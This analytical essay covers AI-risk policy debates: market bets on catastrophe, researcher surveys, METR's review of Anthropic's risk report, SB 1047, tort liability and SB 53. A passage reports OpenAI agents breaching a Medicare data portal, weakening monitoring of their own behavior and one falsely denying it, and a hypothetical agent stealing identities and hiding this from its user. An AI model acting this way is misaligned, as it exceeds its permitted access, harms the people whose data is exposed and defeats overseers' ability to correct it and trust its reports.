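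Cowen's other test is that people who expect catastrophe should be short the market, meaning they should hold positions that gain when share prices fall. The journalist Tom Chivers replied that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, adds that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will transform the world and might end it, and the first belief matters more for any investment decision. In investment terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' position is so hard to tell apart from AI optimism.

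An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows what the test measures. Suppose a short position loses 30 if markets boom and gains 40 if prices fall before a disaster. In a sudden disaster, which has a 10% chance, it gains nothing that anyone can use. Call the chance of an early price fall *p*, which leaves a chance of 0.9 − *p* for a boom. The expected gain is

40*p* − 30(0.9 − *p*) = 70*p* − 27,

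which is zero when *p* is about 39%. Now take someone with Alexander's 33% estimate of extinction, made up of 10% for a sudden disaster and 23% for one that follows a price fall. On average this person would lose about 11 by shorting, despite thinking that humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. Someone who considers AI harmless but puts the chance of an ordinary crash at 50% would gain. The bet thus tests beliefs about timing and prices as well as danger.

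Cowen's best answer, in the August 2026 Marginal Revolution post *Mistakes in financial economics*, is that the worriers can stay invested and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, rather than short anything on that scale. These puts are contracts that pay only if prices fall a long way. Most bad scenarios, he argues, include a period of alarm in which the holder could cash in "well before everyone dies". If the worriers are wrong, they will have spent the money on insurance they did not need.

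This changes the arithmetic a good deal. Suppose, again for illustration, that a put costs 1 and returns a net 15 if prices fall early. With the same 10% chance of a sudden disaster, the buyer breaks even if the chance of an early fall is only about 6%. Many worriers presumably think an early fall is that likely, so Cowen can fairly ask why so few of them buy puts.

They reply that puts expire, so a person who expects trouble within the next twenty years must keep paying for them. At the prices in the example, a buyer who renewed every year would lose money overall if the crash took more than sixteen years to come. Some people who worry about AI also expect it to be extremely profitable until disaster strikes, because profits drive companies to race. And people often fail to insure against things they sincerely fear. In any case, a person's portfolio is evidence of what they believe, but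 very weak evidence of whether the belief is true.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), on the blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan reports giving Greg Colburn $250, which Colburn will repay as $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Paying first avoids the problem of collecting after the world ends. Ignoring interest, Colburn breaks even only if the chance of the world ending by then is 50%. Many people who are very worried about AI would put the chance lower, so they could refuse these terms without hypocrisy.

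### The September 2026 round

The argument resumed after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The hack involved OpenAI, and Cowen treated it as a case of a powerful model going rogue. In a column for The Free Press, which he quoted on Marginal Revolution, he asked anyone discussing the problem to estimate what advanced AI would cost in cybersecurity over the next year or two, preferably as a share of GDP. He feared another overreaction like those he believes Americans had to nuclear power, the Y2K computer bug and thalidomide. Thalidomide is an awkward example, since the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and the United States largely escaped because a Food and Drug Administration reviewer had held up its approval.

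The same column called for a national and "indeed, international effort" to limit such episodes. This was a change from 2023, when Cowen thought international cooperation was not an option. As recently as March 2026, he had warned in The Free Press that America's enemies would not slow their AI development even if the US government did.

Cowen then offered his own numbers, several of which he had a chatbot compile. After news of the hack, the big listed cybersecurity companies lost $65–80 billion, or 8–10% of their value, but had regained about $58 billion by early September. An index fund of American insurers rose 12.0% between 1 May and 3 September, compared with 7.3% for the S&P 500. Munich Re, a reinsurer, expected the global cyber insurance market to grow from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to about $28 billion in 2030. Cowen takes these figures to suggest very high costs, but well short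 of the end of life as we know it.

These prices are hard to interpret. More attacks would hurt a security company whose products had failed, but could also bring it customers. Insurers can raise their premiums or exclude AI from their policies, and they would face no claims after human extinction. Cowen also asked about short-run costs, while many of the people worried about AI had other harms in mind. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, an estimate that a forecast of the cyber insurance market cannot confirm or refute.

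Cowen does ask one question that the worriers should find uncomfortable, which is whether they would ignore a 90% fall in cybersecurity shares. If such a fall would raise their estimate of the danger, its absence should lower that estimate, at least slightly. How much depends on how likely prices are to fall ahead of a disaster, which is also the unknown in the short-selling example.

Better estimates may be possible. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests doing the same for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would depend on the scenarios that officials and insurers chose, but other people could see and dispute them.

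### Surveys, incidents and an outside review

Evidence about AI itself is more directly relevant to the dispute than share prices. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander uses the survey to rebut the idea that companies invented the danger to promote their products, and it is good evidence for that purpose.

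The survey is weaker evidence about the danger. People who build AI systems have no record of forecasting their effects on civilizations, and Cowen could say that they share the illusion he described in 2023. The researchers also answered in 2024, before most of the recent advances. Alexander supposes that the figures would be higher today, which is a plausible guess. Still, anyone who calls extinction a distant possibility now has to explain why most of the people in the field put its probability at one in ten or more.

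By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had misbehaved, according to Fortune. In June one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age. ABC News covered two further disclosures on 20 October, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behavior. One of these agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

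These cases make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a story made up of untested concepts, because agents in ordinary use have now acted against their developers' wishes and interfered with oversight. They do not show that any agent wanted to harm people, or that such failures would grow into a catastrophe. The count of 19 also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed and how many incidents went unnoticed. A defender of permissionless innovation could add that people found these faults by using the technology, as Mittelsteadt would predict. But the three-month delay in Australia suggests that the lessons do not always reach the people who were harmed.

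METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review in October 2026 that partly supports both sides. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

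Cowen can fairly cite the review against people who expected disaster within months. But it covers only one company at one date, and METR did not treat its own uncertainty as evidence of safety. The reassurance comes mainly from what the models could not yet do, so it will weaken as Anthropic builds more capable ones unless the company's safeguards also improve.

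## Rules before or after harm, and the partial agreement on transparency

If safeguards have to improve as models do, the law can either require better safeguards in advance or make companies pay when poor ones fail. Californians argued over that choice for most of 2024, while their legislature considered SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, publish a redacted safety plan, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and made operators of large computing clusters verify their customers' identities, according to a California Assembly analysis. Qureshi endorsed a similar check in a Mercatus study that July. Developers would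 not have needed a license to release a model, but most of the duties applied before any harm had occurred.

Ball attacked the bill at once, while he was at the Hoover Institution and before he joined Mercatus. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill would apply the precautionary principle to all AI development and effectively outlaw new open-source models. In an email that Cowen posted that April as Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), he added that nobody can easily guarantee that a general-purpose tool won't be put to bad use. The bill's draft at the time required developers to vouch for their models under penalty of perjury.

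Ball appeared as a Mercatus scholar in August on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. By then, legislators had removed the perjury clause and a planned new state office for frontier models. They had also replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with the ordinary legal standard of reasonable care. Ball acknowledged the improvement but still opposed the bill. *Guide to SB 1047* records an earlier warning from him and Cowen that regulators, once established, tend to look for more things to regulate.

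Nathan Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, replied on the podcast that companies already owe the public reasonable care and that the bill would only spell out what that involves, such as testing, cybersecurity and thinking about misuse. He admitted that the standard is vague and called this both a bug and a feature. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* disputed the claim, popular among start-up investors, that an honest mistake in a safety plan could send a developer to jail. Mowshowitz argued in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that the bill would not have covered any open-source model then available. That answers the charge that it would have banned open models immediately, but later ones would have crossed its threshold.

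Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in late September. A California Assembly analysis quotes his objection that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

### Ball's case against lawsuits

Ball set out his fullest objection in his April 2025 paper, written at Mercatus but in his own name. He argues that under SB 1047, judges and juries would have decided after a harm how careful the developer should have been to stop its customers from hurting others. They have no special expertise in AI, and the first cases would reach them at random. Victims would tend to sue whoever had the most money, even if a smaller company had deployed the model carelessly. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of what defendants pay, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

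Ball's main argument compares AI to telephone and electricity service. A person who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity supplier to pay for crimes committed with electricity. He thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy and can be misused in even more ways, because people use intelligence for everything they do.

Ball accepts that the analogy weakens the case against regulation, because phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their protection from lawsuits comes with rules they must follow in advance. Ball also does not think that prosecuting misuse is enough. If an AI agent made 10,000 successful frauds possible in a day, he writes, the police would have to chase each one while the developer had little duty to prevent the next. Marar would rather leave such questions to courts, which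 is closer to the standard Mercatus position.

### Damage beyond a company's means

Safety advocates have a different complaint about accountability after harm, which is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Once the possible damage exceeds its assets, further damage costs it nothing. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three levels of safety spending. The last two columns below show the calculated result of each choice for the public and for the company, if the company must pay for any harm it causes, up to the limit of its assets.

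| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | Company's expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society's total cost, counting both spending and damage, is lowest if the company spends $200 million, but the company minimizes its own total expected cost, at $60 million, by spending $10 million.

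The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, because extra precautions then improve its chances in court. That helps a little in this example, because the company saves $10 million by choosing the $50 million programme if a court would accept it as reasonable care. But the company's expected payouts never exceed $100 million, so no rule about compensation could make the $200 million programme worth buying. Fear for its reputation or a legal requirement might.

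Some harm is also beyond compensation. A court can order payment to the families of people killed in an attack, but after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim. The argument that society learns from its mistakes and then writes better rules works only if society survives those mistakes.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage companies from looking for danger. If a developer tests its model for a dangerous ability and finds it, a plaintiff can use the result as evidence that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the risk. That knowledge can bring punitive damages on top of compensation. Other industries have the same problem, but their regulators often require the tests anyway. In AI, the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do.

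The strength of this effect is hard to judge. A company can also use a record of careful testing in its defence, and OpenAI published its cases of misbehaving agents while facing lawsuits over other harms. Nobody outside the companies knows what they have chosen not to investigate. Ramakrishnan doubts that heavier penalties for failing to investigate would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to study and reduce risks, with independent parties checking their work. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan had argued in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. Ramakrishnan explains the change by saying that highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

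### Weil's defence of liability

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability is well suited to AI because people disagree so much about its dangers. Regulators who approve products in advance must first agree on how much risk is acceptable. Liability does not require that agreement, since a developer that is right to think its model safe will pay little and one that is wrong will pay a lot. Weil was answering another academic, Kevin Frazier, not Mercatus, but he shares the Mercatus view that officials know too little about AI to write good rules for it.

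Unlike advocates of a light touch, Weil wants strict liability in at least some cases. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The victims might be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, so a negligence claim could fail. Under a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, the developer would pay if a person who did the same thing would be liable and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model could have foreseen it.

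Ramakrishnan replies that courts applying negligence law can already treat releasing an unpredictable model as careless, as they do when a company sells a drug too harmful for anyone to take. Both of them have an answer for the identity thief. Neither form of liability solves the problem in the table, though Weil mentions that federal law could require insurance, which would make more money available to pay claims against each developer.

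### Licensing and the events of June 2026

Free-market critics usually object that licensing burdens start-ups more than large companies. Ball thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and he worries more about lobbying by the professions that AI threatens. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could all press a single AI regulator to slow the technology down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their own work. Mercatus scholars also fear that officials with the power to grant permission will use it arbitrarily.

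The federal government tested that fear in June 2026. An executive order set up what it called a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department took an export-control action against Anthropic that kept the company's two most advanced models off the market until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

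This is good evidence for the worry about arbitrary power. A developer cannot know how to satisfy rules it cannot read, and an official who dislikes a company has the discretion to act on that dislike. The evidence that licensing protects large companies is weaker, since the government acted against two of the largest. Small developers might still find a 30-day wait harder to bear than large ones would.

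The episode is also awkward for Mercatus because Congress had passed no licensing law. A statute could at least have set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, though it would also have made the need for permission permanent.

Two months earlier, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) had warned that a government without the expertise to regulate AI might act late and clumsily. It also described a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Partly because of that dispute, Winter and Bullock decided against recommending wider emergency powers over AI, even though a real emergency might call for them.

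### Four proposals from opponents on SB 1047

About two weeks after Newsom's veto, a critic and a supporter of the bill published a joint plan in Time. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Ball, writing as a Mercatus fellow, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who ran the AI Futures Project, proposed four measures that companies could adopt voluntarily or legislators could require.

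A company would tell the public when a model still in development first showed a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and the government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

They would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to do. Users could then tell whether a strange answer was a fault or a design choice, and outsiders could point out problems in the principles. Ball and Kokotajlo thought people had a democratic right to this information about systems that would spread through the economy and government.

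The third measure concerned safety cases, in which a company explains why its model will pursue the intended goals, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could remove sensitive details before publication, and no regulator would have to approve the safety case. Those redactions could matter a lot, as METR found with Anthropic's risk report.

Finally, the law would protect employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo thought the last version of SB 1047 came close to getting this right and offered it as a starting point.

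They said they still disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 but did not elaborate. Their list suggests that they differed over the bill's audits and legal duty of care, which it drops, while keeping the whistleblower protections and something like the published safety plans. On a Lawfare podcast after the veto, Ball called transparency about safety plans "just a good idea in general for the industry" and added that it would have helped to clarify what reasonable care meant.

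### Ball's plan for private regulators

Six months later, in April 2025, Ball published a paper that went well beyond disclosure. It proposes a market in regulation, an idea he takes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

1. A legislature creates a public commission, which licenses private bodies to set safety and security standards for AI developers. Each body must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
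2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies, which certifies that the company meets its standards and audits it every year.
3. While it holds the certificate, the developer is immune from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws the certificate because the company has broken its standards.
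5. The commission audits the private bodies too, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations. Every developer which that body certified then loses its immunity.

The last step is meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient regulator by exposing each company to the failures of the others. Despite the immunity, victims could still sue if a model escaped from the developer's own tests and defrauded people, and consumer protection and civil rights law would still apply. Ball suggests that legislators could also withhold full immunity above some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

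Ball describes the plan as preemptive because it aims to prevent harm. It even includes licensing, though for regulators rather than models. The plan therefore differs from the Mercatus Center's programme for 2026, which promoted accountability after harm.

For people worried about catastrophe, the weakest point is the incentive to join. Immunity is valuable to a company only to the extent that it expects to pay damages. As the table shows, its expected payout for the largest disasters is small compared with the damage, so immunity gives it little reason to guard against them. A reckless developer could also stay out. And if a customer with no money misused a certified model, the victims would lose their claim against the one party that could pay.

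The regulators raise doubts too. Ramakrishnan, writing about expert witnesses rather than Ball's plan, notes that many leading outside testers once worked for the big developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models. Ball foresees some of this and suggests making staff sell their shares and capping the number who come from industry. But a private regulator that is too lenient risks only its future fees, unless legislators make it put up money in advance. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence if that would expose half the industry to lawsuits at once.

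Winter and Bullock like the general idea and say they would support a well-designed version. They add that it cannot replace government expertise, because the commission needs capable staff to judge the private regulators. Ball agrees that the commission is essential.

### SB 53 and the limits of agreement

California's next attempt was much closer to the joint proposal than to SB 1047. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it also creates a system for reporting critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections. A California Assembly analysis called its approach "very light-touch", and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that it dropped SB 1047's liability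 for catastrophic harm. Its new whistleblower protections are narrower than Ball and Kokotajlo wanted. Winter and Bullock point out that they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks.

Some free-market groups were content with California's SB 53. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised the law for giving the state information while leaving room to experiment. Current Mercatus scholars' views on SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act are less clear. The center's programme for 2026 does not mention disclosure laws. Both state laws single out frontier developers, which conflicts somewhat with a preference for regulating uses, but neither requires permission to release a model. Marar supports a federal law that overrides state AI rules, which could displace both laws, depending on what Congress put in their place. Qureshi's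 proposal that companies disclose large training runs suggests some support for disclosure rules, but it dates from 2024.

Ball's later views cannot fill this gap, because he had left Mercatus. His views and Mercatus's are easily confused. In April 2025, for example, he cited his paper with Ramakrishnan, on regulating AI companies as entities, as a forthcoming Mercatus publication, but the Carnegie Endowment published it in July, when he was working at the White House. The paper suggests that frontier regulation might, at a minimum, require developers to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities that emerge.

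Winter and Bullock are among those who take catastrophic risk seriously but agree with the free-market side on several points. They reject both a ban on AI research and a requirement that companies prove a model safe before release, and they think the hands-off approach to the early internet has held up well. They also concede that SB 1047 would have missed a leading model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built within months of the veto. The bill would have covered only models costing $100 million, and the final training run for DeepSeek's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Mercatus scholars often criticize early rules on similar grounds.

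But they think Thierer's permissionless innovation fails for a technology that may matter as much to armies as nuclear fission did. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expert staff, testing and secure ways to collect information, so that officials can regulate competently if they have to. They think mandatory reports to the government would be a small burden, since a rule proposed under President Biden would have amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months. Independent audits would come next. They also opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1, because it would have blocked state transparency rules without replacing them with federal ones.

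Other safety advocates think disclosure is not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". It cites companies' own statements that their models pose greater biological risks, and their discovery that people were using the models in cyberattacks. Under the plan Ball and Kokotajlo published, a company could admit that its safety case was weak and release the model anyway. Outsiders could criticise it, and victims could sue later. Ramakrishnan instead wants independent parties to have the legal power to make developers deal with such risks before anyone is hurt.
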